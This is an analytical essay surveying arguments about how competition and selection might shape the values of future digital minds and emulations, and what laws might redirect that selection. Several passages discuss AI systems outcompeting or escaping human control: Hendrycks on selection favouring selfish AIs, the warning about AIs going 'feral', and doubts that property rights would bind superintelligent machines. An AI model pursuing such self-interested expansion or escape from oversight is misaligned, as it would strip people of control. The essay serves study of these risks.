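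In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worthwhile. Humour, love, games, art and friendship once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or came from traits that did. The most successful minds in a future economy might do only repetitive work, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive by serving as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and wit or dancing may have advertised similar qualities in humans. But many such displays attract mates, which copies don't need. Lenders already prefer bank statements to designer suits, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less need of displays. Even if displays that demand effort or resources survived, they might be worthless in themselves. Bostrom's example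 is the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed wealth.

Bostrom uses the name "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep consciousness and an interest in such activities. He distinguishes two ways other minds could outcompete them. They could lose their resources and die out, as a species does when a rival takes over its habitat. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of population and wealth keeps shrinking. If a billion eudaemonic minds survive while the total population grows from two billion to a trillion, their share falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

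Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage" would be outcompeted only in the sense that its share of total wealth would shrink, which he presents as something people could get used to. Bostrom calls even that outcome a disaster, because the fitter minds would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic minds could have used better. Their disagreement is partly about what the new minds are like. If most of them lead lives worth living, the resources haven't been wasted, but if none of them are conscious, it is hard to see what good the growth has done. Bostrom also mentions a more hopeful case, in which property-owning robots without feelings might raise total wealth so much that eudaemonic minds end up with more resources despite having a smaller share.

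Bostrom says that he "will not claim that this is what will happen", though people sometimes cite these scenarios as predictions. He wants to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing good things just because it has so far. He thinks we have no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that future competition would favour minds like these. He needs only a mechanism that could work and no known obstacle to show that a bad outcome is possible. Someone would have to show that consciousness or fun reduces growth before we should expect that outcome.

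### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Hanson's spurs accept a short life because they feel that someone very like them carries on. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups built around this attitude. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

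A superorganism could avoid the hours when its members would be tired, bored, distracted or asleep. It could save one member at the moment of its best performance, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about itself would try to escape deletion. A superorganism could also try thousands of ways of educating or altering a member, keep the best result and delete the rest, so its lead might grow with time.

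Even a modest advantage could be decisive when wages are close to costs. Suppose hardware rents for $1 an hour, and an ordinary emulation translates ten pages in that time while a member of a superorganism translates twelve. The superorganism can profitably add workers until the price of a page falls to a twelfth of a dollar. At that price, its members earn just enough to cover their rent, but the ordinary emulation earns only 83 cents an hour. With another 17 cents an hour in investment income, it could stay alive, but it couldn't afford copies. Minds with an endowment would therefore be outcompeted in the milder of Bostrom's two senses, and minds that live on wages alone in the fatal one.

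Shulman thinks that some people already have the attitudes a superorganism needs. He cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the faculty surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. The survey didn't cover whether a person survives if only an earlier copy of them lives on, which is closer to what a deleted emulation would face. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country. Even a mind that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another. If it values two copies equally, it does best when neither favours itself over the other.

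Competition between countries could spread superorganisms further. A country that banned them might fall behind economically. Shulman also gives a military reason, using the example of a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy completely but lead to retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. A country of ordinary emulations would find that prospect terrible, because each of them fears death. A superorganism could treat the loss much like its everyday deletions and replace the dead with copies on new hardware.

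We can infer from Shulman's argument how the winners would treat their own lives, but little about what they would want. A superorganism's shared aim might be growth or protecting the rainforest. It would be unusually good at keeping its original aim, because it could delete each copy before experience changed that copy's values. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with care. He also warns that harsh competition could force superorganisms to adopt risky alterations that raise output but change their values.

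### Natural selection or domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks extends the argument from emulations to minds designed from scratch. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. He argues that AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. He expects selection to favour systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Altruism evolves in nature when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, and he doubts that advanced AI systems would have either reason to be kind to us. To counter this pressure, he proposes designing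 AI systems' motives carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that this is a string of verbal arguments and that a formal model is needed. The earlier examples of mutation–selection balance all meet Lewontin's conditions, yet the favoured values persist when leakage is low and die out when it is high. We can therefore use the conditions to establish that selection is happening, but we need a model to work out how far it will go.

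In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy the conditions, but deny that it must therefore produce selfishness. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, variation arises without foresight, changes are small, and individuals inherit traits only from their parents. AI developers borrow features from competitors' systems, redesign large parts at once and have some idea of what a change will do. The process therefore looks more like animal breeding, where breeders decide which animals reproduce and often choose gentle and obedient ones. A firm under fierce competitive pressure can still select for docility if it wants docile products.

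Domestication can produce enormous populations. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the weight of all mammals. Cattle became numerous without being ambitious, and Caplan's docile emulations would multiply in much the same way, under the control of owners who have a use for them. So the domestication reply casts doubt on Hendrycks's prediction of ruthless minds, but not on the prediction that minds chosen for usefulness could come to outnumber all others.

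It also depends on the breeders staying in charge. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they went "feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar line in a paper that Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls an important contribution to the debate. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they put cases in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction in a separate category, "breeder scenarios". They also warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

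Hanson's contract lawyer was never domesticated. She owns herself and decides when to make a copy, so she has the reproductive independence that Boudry and Friederich fear in AI systems. A lender who will finance only pliable copies has some of a breeder's control, but only until she repays the loan. The domestication reply is therefore strongest for designed minds that someone owns, and weakest for emulations that have the legal rights of the people they were copied from.

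### What the takeover depends on

The takeover needs open competition, in which willing minds may copy themselves and sell their work freely. Hanson told Hughes that he starts with light regulation because it makes the simplest model, not because he recommends it. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though it would need intrusive surveillance. Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control evolution. In a later blog post, Hanson says that even if a government rations reproduction, selection will favour lineages that are good at winning its approval, and they will still end up wanting descendants. But those lineages might have little in common with people who work long hours for low pay.

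Selection also requires variation. Bostrom thinks some already exists, because he considers it safe to assume that at least a few living people would copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Preventing copying errors wouldn't remove those people. But selection among existing humans can't produce anyone more extreme than the most extreme human. Going further would require new variation, which could come from tweaking minds, recombining their modules or letting them change with experience. A superorganism that deletes its copies before experience changes them would remove the last of these sources.

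The outcome also depends on how rare the favoured traits are. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group points out that if many people would agree to have copies of themselves work for low wages, employers wouldn't need to select hard for willingness. They could choose mainly for skill, and the resulting population might have fairly ordinary values.

Finally, the position assumes that pursuing other aims slows growth. Hanson weakens this assumption in his replies to Caplan and Alexander, where he defends the humanity of emulations by arguing that breaks, friendships and wandering minds help people work. If so, selection would preserve those things, and values would change less than the talk of extreme minds suggests. Only aims that slow growth more than they help it would be at risk. Hanson's clearest example is the desire to raise children, which he thinks may be among the hardest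 human desires to change. But once factories can copy trained adults, a child is nearly always a poor investment.

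## Position two: patient owners take over, whatever they value

On this second position, selection among owners favours patience, and a patient owner could value almost anything. Hanson's willing workers could fill an economy and own hardly any of it, because someone else collects the rent on their hardware. Owners who reinvest nearly all of that rent may eventually hold almost everything, while the holdings of those who spend it all don't grow. The patient owners would then direct most of the world's resources according to their own values.

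### Ramsey's two classes

The economics behind this position goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, but he also worked out what happens when people do. A family's discount rate, d, is the yearly rate at which future enjoyment loses weight in its decisions. At 2 percent, a pleasure 35 years away counts for about half as much as the same pleasure today.

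A family can spend a pound now or save it at an interest rate r. Ramsey found that under the best plan, the benefit of spending one more pound falls at a rate of r − d per year. If r is higher than d, the family spends little at first and more later, so it accumulates capital. If r is lower than d, it spends heavily at first, uses up its capital and borrows as much as lenders allow.

On his last page, Ramsey applied this to families that last forever and have different discount rates. He assumed that any family could reach "bliss", the highest possible enjoyment, on a finite income, and that nobody could survive below a subsistence level. The economy reaches equilibrium only when every family with a discount rate below the interest rate has reached bliss and every other family is at the subsistence level. Society would then have two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident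 at the subsistence level".

In Ramsey's model, several families can end up at the top because each stops saving once it reaches bliss. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied households that never reach such a point and can't borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household holds all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. New capital pushes the interest rate down, and the most patient household keeps saving until the rate falls to its own discount rate. At that rate, everyone else would rather spend their capital than keep it. The most patient household needs to be only slightly more patient than the next, though a small difference could take millennia to have its full effect.

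Suppose household A discounts the future at 2 percent a year and household B at 4 percent, and A starts with a tenth of all capital. For simplicity, let capital earn 5 percent a year however much of it there is, and let nobody earn wages. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in a household's spending lowers the benefit of its next pound by 1 percent. Each household then does best by spending a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. A's wealth therefore grows by 3 percent a year (5 minus 2) and B's by 1 percent (5 minus 4). A owns half of all capital after 110 years and 99 percent after about 340.

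Both households earn the same interest, so the gap between their growth rates is 2 percentage points at any interest rate. Patience therefore has little effect on their shares of wealth in an economy that grows very fast and then reaches its limits. If capital earned 50 percent, A's growth rate would be only 1.04 times B's. B's wealth would grow a millionfold in 30 years, while A's share would rise from 10 to 17 percent. At 5 percent interest, B's wealth would take about 1,400 years to grow that much, and A would own almost everything by the end.

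Patience could matter more than this suggests, for two reasons. First, selection for patience needn't stop when growth does, since an impatient owner of land or sunlight can still sell it to a patient one. Second, fast minds may be impatient in calendar time. If a mind runs at a hundred times human speed and discounts at 2 percent per year of its own experience, it discounts at 200 percent per calendar year. It would run down its capital even at 50 percent interest, and owners who think slowly, or don't mind how long they wait, would end up with what it sold.

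Saving also depends on preferences other than the discount rate. Suppose A wants a comfortable life and not much more, so that each 1 percent rise in its spending lowers the benefit of the next pound by 3 percent instead of 1. It then has less reason to save for a richer future, and its wealth grows at only 1 percent a year, the same as B's. An owner who always wants more data centres doesn't lose this reason to save. In a growing economy, selection therefore favours aims that more money can always serve, which slightly qualifies the claim that patient owners take over whatever they value.

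Ramsey explicitly assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings and that no disaster would destroy them. He considered future wars and earthquakes his most serious omission. A family that lasts forever with a fixed discount rate is in effect a lineage that passes on its values perfectly. Over a 30-year generation, A's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.8 relative to B's. But if a tenth of A's wealth passes in each generation to heirs as impatient as B, patient owners' share settles at 78 percent of all wealth instead of 100. If 45 percent passes to such heirs, the share eventually falls to zero.

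### Being right as well as patient

Owners also bet against one another, and the ones with better forecasts tend to win. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. In his 2000 paper *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Alvaro Sandroni showed that among traders who have the same discount rate and choose how much to save, the accurate ones drive out the others.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) gave a more general answer for complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every possible future event. A trader survives if their share of consumption doesn't shrink to nothing. In these markets, survival depends only on discount rates and beliefs, not on what traders enjoy or how they feel about risk. All else equal, traders have an advantage if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their starting beliefs don't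 exclude the truth. Among these traders, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage.

In simple cases, one can measure impatience and error in the same units. Suppose the harvest is good in 60 percent of years, and traders can buy claims that pay out in good years or in bad ones. One trader knows the odds, and another thinks they are even. If both have the tastes assumed for households A and B, the second trader's wealth grows more slowly than the first's by an average of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, a year. This equals the gap in patience between the households, so if A believed the odds were even and B knew the true odds, A's advantage would disappear. If they could make the bet every day instead of every year, even a very patient household would soon lose almost everything to a better-informed one.

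This matters for values because many values come with claims about the world. A movement that expects history to end on a particular date, or a particular technology to fail, will lose money to patient owners who expect otherwise. It could drop the forecasts and keep its ideals, but some movements would have little left to teach without their forecasts.

Blume and Easley show that the market selection hypothesis fails when people can't buy claims on some events, and that tastes can then affect survival. For example, a woman who wrongly expects ruin in old age would overpay for insurance against it if anyone sold it, and her mistake would cost her money. If nobody sells it, she saves heavily instead, and the mistake makes her rich. Real markets lack claims on most of the events that would matter to a lineage of digital minds, such as whether courts in the next century will recognise copies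 as heirs. In later work, Blume and Easley found that even in complete markets, their earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

Patient owners would get ahead almost entirely by spending less, because patience has little effect on which assets they should buy. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a result that Robert Merton proved in 1969. Under certain assumptions, including that returns in one period don't depend on earlier ones, an investor's discount rate affects how fast she spends but not which assets she holds. In practice, returns do depend slightly on earlier ones. Using historical data, the essay finds that this would lead an investor who doesn't discount to hold at most $1.78 of shares for each dollar she owns, compared with $1.74 for an investor who discounts at 3 percent.

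### Christiano's case for an altruistic future

Ramsey's thrifty families save for their own later enjoyment. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano makes a broader argument about anyone who cares how the distant future turns out. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spent everything on making people happy today, he and his descendants would expand unchecked. She does better to gather resources as he does, or organise others to stop him, and spend on happiness later. The two would therefore behave in much the same way for a very long time, so selection would favour neither's values.

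Christiano then has to explain why evolution has produced so many creatures that seem to want only to survive and multiply. He argues that animals follow drives rather than reason backwards from distant outcomes, so only those whose drives led them to multiply left many descendants. Human organisations have a milder version of this problem. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand easily, while those that want to grow for some further purpose struggle to do so without compromising it. Christiano thinks selection would stop favouring some values over others if people could build organisations or machines able to expand simply because expansion is useful.

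Selection would still favor patient people. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. Parents who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and citizens who care about the government in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win this year. Christiano says that if selection works efficiently, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then. Preferences about one's own life would gradually lose their influence on the world.

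Christiano differs from Hanson, who expects selection to produce minds that explicitly want descendants. Christiano's argument requires only that minds want something in the far future and understand that resources will help them get it. The disagreement is largely about whether wanting something other than descendants slows growth in the meantime.

Christiano's hope for an altruistic future also depends on which preferences remain once near-term and selfish ones have faded. He thinks that when people consider the far future, they tend to make judgements that others would praise. Most also want future people to keep thinking about what is good, and dislike locking in today's opinions. Those who care most about their own family or nation rarely want to spend a large fraction of civilisation's resources on themselves, and people's concern for others seems to widen as their basic needs are met.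 He guesses that a bargain among everyone's long-term interests might be ten times worse, by his standards, than a world run on his own values, but doubts it would be a thousand times worse.

This step depends on what patient people happen to value now, and patience itself does not support it. Christiano says his evidence comes mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. People can also express generosity towards the year 3000 without giving anything up for it. The argument concerns only those who would go without things now to have an effect then, and they count in proportion to their wealth.

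In a group of 1,000 people who save for the far future, 600 might be altruists with 1 unit of wealth each, and 400 might want to glorify their own families and have 10 units each. The altruists would be 60 percent of the savers but own only 13 percent of the savings. If both groups save at the same rate, the altruists will still own 13 percent after impatient people have spent their fortunes. Their share could easily fall, because altruists also want to help people in need today, and dynasties have fewer such reasons to spend.

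Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources, because self-interest gives people little reason to create large numbers of new people or to make sure that those people enjoy their lives. This depends on the moral view that twice as many happy people is twice as good.

In a comment on the essay, a reader pointed out that Christiano had made three assumptions about the transition to machine intelligence: people would build machines with stable long-term goals before much more evolution took place, they would give those machines altruistic values, and the machines would be able to compete with less far-sighted rivals. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the probability that things would go well between 50 and 90 percent.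 He was more confident about the third assumption, because a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run unless it first wins some irreversible victory. The reader replied that the stable machines people can build in time might be too inefficient to survive. Both could be right if rivals eliminate the early, inefficient far-sighted machines before foresight becomes an advantage.

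### If machines can replace workers

In Becker's model, people without capital still have wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if machines could do all the work. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to rise from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and each hour of work earned more. But if robots can do the work, owners can keep accumulating capital without driving down their returns, and their share of all income rises towards 100 percent.

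Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But houses make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house would be of little use in an automated economy. Company shares are much more concentrated, and Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for them at well over 0.9. They suggest that income inequality might level off at around 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

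People don't all save at the same rate, so Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing from there. At present, an heir who wastes a fortune can go out to work, and his children may build another. Without wages, a family that splurges can hardly ever recover. Large investors may also continue to earn more than small ones. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Families could use trusts to stop their heirs from spending, and AI agents might be better than human trustees at sticking to such a policy. (Whether past fortunes lasted in this way is a matter for the historical evidence.)

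According to Trammell and Patel, the earth will go to owners who start out richest, save the most, are best at binding themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take the right amount of risk. They use the Kelly rule for the right amount of risk, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time. A bettor who follows the rule stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, and their wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet in the long run. A bettor who stakes two fifths slowly goes broke despite the favourable odds, and one who stakes everything loses it all on the first losing bet.

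Some patient people would be tempted to stake everything. If a philanthropist values the billionth happy life as much as the first, she maximises the expected number of happy lives by betting all she has each time, and will almost certainly end up with nothing. Her values give her a strong reason to save, but they also lead her to take risks that owners with more modest aims would refuse. This is consistent with Blume and Easley's conclusion that attitudes to risk don't affect survival, because their traders choose how much to save, whereas Trammell and Patel's claim about the Kelly rule compares investors who all save at the same rate.

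Trammell and Patel think that a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. A flat tax on wealth wouldn't help, since it slows household A and household B equally. A tax that costs A an extra 2 percentage points a year would cancel its lead, and so would a law that made every household spend at least 4 percent of its wealth. The progressive tax needs international agreement because owners can build their next robot factory wherever taxes are lowest, perhaps in international waters or space.

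They add that if governments permanently limited inequality, the future could belong to people with the highest birthrates instead. Parents currently have to divide their money and attention among their children, but a guaranteed income for every child eases much of that constraint. The effect would be far stronger with digital minds, since a sponsor could produce a new claimant in minutes. Redistribution would therefore shift selection from patience toward replication, unless the law also limited who could create new minds.

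### What the critics dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, but he thinks a share of 100 percent would take extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for workers in every task, or capital must go on accumulating forever. The second requires the return on new machines to stay above depreciation plus the return that savers demand for waiting, however many machines there are. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If computer chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, new chips must always earn more than 33 percent a year. Once they don't, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

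Trammell himself later took up another reason for doubt. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that part of their value comes from a human having made or done them. A robot can't replace a footballer if the fans want to watch people. Rich owners might therefore pay a good deal of their income to human workers, though the owners who come out ahead under position two are those who spend the least on such goods.

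These are good objections to the claim that workers will earn nothing, but they weaken the claim about patience less. In Becker's model, capital stops accumulating and workers keep their wages, yet the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. In Albrecht's benchmark, households share one rate of impatience and supply capital whenever it earns more than that rate. If their rates differed, the most patient household would end up with all the capital there too, though that capital might earn 70 percent of all income instead of 100.

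Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax makes them save less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. An international agreement wouldn't prevent this, since savers can escape the tax by consuming. But a government might accept lower wages to prevent a single lineage from owning everything. Tom Holden, another economist, would rather tax consumption, because he thinks the inequality that matters is in consumption. That is a reasonable view about human welfare, but household A consumes very little relative to its wealth, so a consumption tax would leave its lead intact.

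The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects to the unstated ones. These are that humans will keep owning most capital and controlling their own decisions while machines far outthink them, and that everyone will respect property rights on any scale, up to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd to imagine machines with such abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025.

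Position two depends more on secure property than on human ownership. One worry is that digital minds will come to own the capital. Mowshowitz expects this if the law lets them own property, since the best returns would go to minds set to pursue them. Present owners would lose their position, but selection would still favour patience among the new owners. A separate worry is that nobody's property will be safe. If stronger lineages can take what weaker ones have saved, patience mostly makes the weaker ones richer targets, and selection favours military strength or skill at forming alliances.

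### Owning hardware and choosing minds

An owner's values shape a digital mind only if the owner has a say in what the mind is like. Most people who own shares in a data centre have no say. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public shares held by households as of 2023, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. Even large shareholders mostly receive dividends and let managers decide what the machines run, and the managers may leave that decision to customers.

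Suppose a company owns hardware for a million minds and rents it out. The rainforest foundation rents enough for 400,000, and a pension fund owns a tenth of the company. The foundation's values then guide 40 percent of the minds, though it owns no hardware, and the pension fund's stake gives it no influence over any of them. The company could refuse to host the foundation's minds, or a government could forbid it from doing so. If someone else designed the foundation's minds, that designer has also shaped what they want.

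A patient owner who cares only about returns will rent to whoever pays most. Under heavy competition, that could well be the copies of Hanson's contract lawyer. The population could then look as position one predicts while patient owners hold the wealth, as position two predicts, and finance minds that don't share their values. The owners could change this whenever they chose by spending their wealth on creating minds they approved of, but they became rich by putting off spending. An owner who plans to fill a galaxy with happy people in ten thousand years, and one who plans to fill it with statues of his grandfather, may run identical data centres until then. If neither ever starts to spend, the difference in their values will have no effect.

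## Position three: rules on creation can stop or redirect selection

The first two positions take the law as given. Hanson's willing workers multiply because nobody stops them from copying themselves and selling the copies' labour, and patient owners get ahead because courts protect their savings. A legislature could change either condition. The third position holds that the law helps determine which lineages grow, so a society that dislikes the direction of selection can try to change it.

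### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two responses if open competition would drive out eudaemonic minds, which are conscious and care about things like art and friendship. We could try to prevent their competitors from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic minds do well.

Bostrom doesn't think prevention can be enough. Checking each copy against the original before running it could almost eliminate copying errors. But minds also change when they learn, mature, install new abilities or borrow one another's modules, and the results may be impossible to predict. Stopping all such changes might require a society that bans experiments and never reorganises itself, which he thinks would be bad in itself. He would keep prevention for particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

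The remaining option is to change the conditions of selection. Bostrom denies that this means propping up the weak, because social arrangements already help determine who counts as strong. A talent for contract law, for example, is useless where there are no courts. The law also needn't favour eudaemonic minds everywhere, because many other kinds of mind would be harmless or useful to them. The only dangerous ones are those that reduce the total space available to eudaemonic minds.

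His example is a tax on outsourcing, which means renting mental modules instead of running a whole mind. Suppose a rack of hardware that does accounts earns $200 a year running modules and $90 running a whole mind. A rack that teaches earns $100 running modules and $90 running a whole mind. A ban on outsourcing would waste $110 a year on every rack that does accounts. With a yearly tax of $15 on each rack of modules, modules would still do the accounts, because they would earn $185 after tax. Whole minds would do the teaching, because modules would earn only $85 after tax. The government could use the revenue to subsidise whole minds further.

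### Why the market might not be enough

People who value eudaemonic minds could pay for them, without any tax. After all, governments don't usually tax investment to make sure that people enjoy themselves today. Bostrom has three doubts about leaving this to the market.

Property rights may be weak. Lineages that care only about growth could become powerful enough to rob the others, whether in a coup, through many small thefts or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Some theft would go the other way, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfect enforcement protects only what someone already owns. Unclaimed resources in space would go to whoever arrived first, which he expects to be the fastest-growing lineages.

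He also doubts that the values of the first eudaemonic minds would last. If some of them or their descendants lose those values, an equal number of other minds must acquire them to make up the loss. This is the leakage problem from the earlier equations, and patient saving doesn't solve it.

His last doubt concerns free riders. Suppose it costs $1 million to keep eudaemonic minds in existence, and each of a million people would gladly pay $10 to ensure it. Together they would pay ten times the cost. But no single $10 makes a noticeable difference, so everyone may leave the paying to others, and the minds may disappear even though everyone wanted them. This would matter less if position two were right and a few patient owners held most of the wealth. An owner who had a third of the world's capital and cared about the minds could pay for them alone.

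### Whether one country could do it alone

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such policies. A country can regulate the minds inside its borders, but if the rules reduce its output, countries without them will outgrow it, and selection will continue among countries instead of among minds.

Hughes's proposal in his debate with Hanson shows how this could happen. He suggests that every emulation should have to spend at least 30 percent of its processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of hardware, and only one adopts this rule. If the enrichment doesn't make the minds more productive, the regulated country produces 70 percent as much as its rival. If the rival grows at 5 percent a year and both reinvest the same share of output, the regulated country grows at 3.5 percent. After about 150 years, the rival's economy is ten times as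 large.

The law might not last that long. Bostrom points out that a government that expects to fall behind may drop its policy before any rival threatens it. Shulman, who considers economies that double within weeks, also expects countries to abandon their restrictions on superorganisms to avoid giving a less regulated rival a decisive lead.

A defensive advantage could save the regulated country. If it can hold off an attacker ten times its size, it is safe until its own economy has grown about 215-fold, and if resources run out before then, the rival never becomes large enough to conquer it. A cheaper law would be much easier to defend. If the law cost 5 percent of output instead of 30, the rival would reach ten times the country's size only after the country had grown by a factor of 10^19. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong against expensive rules in a world with a lot of growth left,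 and weak against cheap rules in a world near its limits. (Even a safe country would have a shrinking share of the world's resources, which Bostrom would still count as a great loss.)

Bostrom and Shulman note that nearly all future resources lie in space, even counting only the Solar System, so today's borders leave most of them unallocated. If everything valuable already had an owner, secure territory would be enough to let each country run its own land as it liked and keep its share. They think a country might prefer to grow until it dominates everyone else and can coerce them easily, rather than start a damaging war now. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. An agreed division of space would also give slower-growing countries a share they could keep.

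A treaty could work if it covered every power capable of outgrowing the rest. Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other might enforce one. Each contributes copies of its own trusted emulations to joint inspection teams, which run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, so they can't pass on secrets, and the teams are regularly reset to an earlier saved state. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. The less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side could inspect it for hidden functions. This fails if the less sophisticated side can't build a capable enough bot.

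Bostrom might reply that such a treaty is already a singleton. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. He also says a singleton could be minimal and barely disturb its inhabitants' lives. This definition makes his claim hard to dispute, but also much less demanding than it sounds, because countries might need to agree only on a minimum tax on new minds and a division of unclaimed resources.

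They might not be able to agree even on that. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that species and human organisations achieve much more loyalty and agreement on values at small scales than at large ones. He sees no reason to expect emulations to extend this to a whole civilisation. But he also says that parties can coordinate without sharing values, and that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman expects from superorganisms. If he is right, his doubts apply more to a world of like-minded copies than to a limited treaty.

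War wouldn't necessarily destroy the eudaemonic minds. Bostrom expects shifting alliances that include both kinds of mind. If minds could prove that their commitment to an alliance was permanent, each alliance would have a reason to bid for uncommitted minds, and some eudaemonic minds could obtain lasting protection from the winners. He considers war a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a stable alliance that the parties could have set up directly.

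A country might also avoid falling behind by postponing what it cares about. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, builds on Christiano's argument that altruists can compete for resources now and spend them later. He thinks far-sighted altruists could stay competitive with other power seekers, though he expects them to remain a minority. This helps a country that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people, but not one whose law promises free time to the minds alive today, because postponing the law would break that promise.

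### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

Bostrom and Shulman say that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and electorates. This is a reason to regulate even if the result isn't bleak, since voters who didn't mind the new values would still have had no say in them.

Besides the bonds and birth permits in their garden-debris example, Shulman and Bostrom consider constitutional changes for a world where people can duplicate themselves. Without such changes, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. They suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with the copies.

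Suppose one of a thousand citizens makes 9,000 copies of herself. If each mind gets one vote, she and her copies have 90 percent of the votes. If they share her original vote, they have 0.1 percent, and each has about a nine-thousandth of a vote. Hughes suggests that a legislature might instead need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. If both had to approve each law, she and her copies would control the chamber of bodies but have almost no share of the other, so they could block laws but not pass them alone.

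Vote sharing as proposed applies to duplicates, so a sponsor could evade it by designing thousands of minds that differ slightly. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to apply it to every mind that someone pays to create. Bostrom and Shulman also mention limiting the political power of minds that come from illegal mass copying, even if those minds are just like everyone else. This removes much of the incentive to break the law, but it also penalises minds that had no choice about how they came to exist.

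Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the rules and who design later minds to do the same. If this worked, the minds that outnumbered humans would protect human rights and property. The proposal depends on designers getting the minds' values right and on those values lasting.

### How the rules compare

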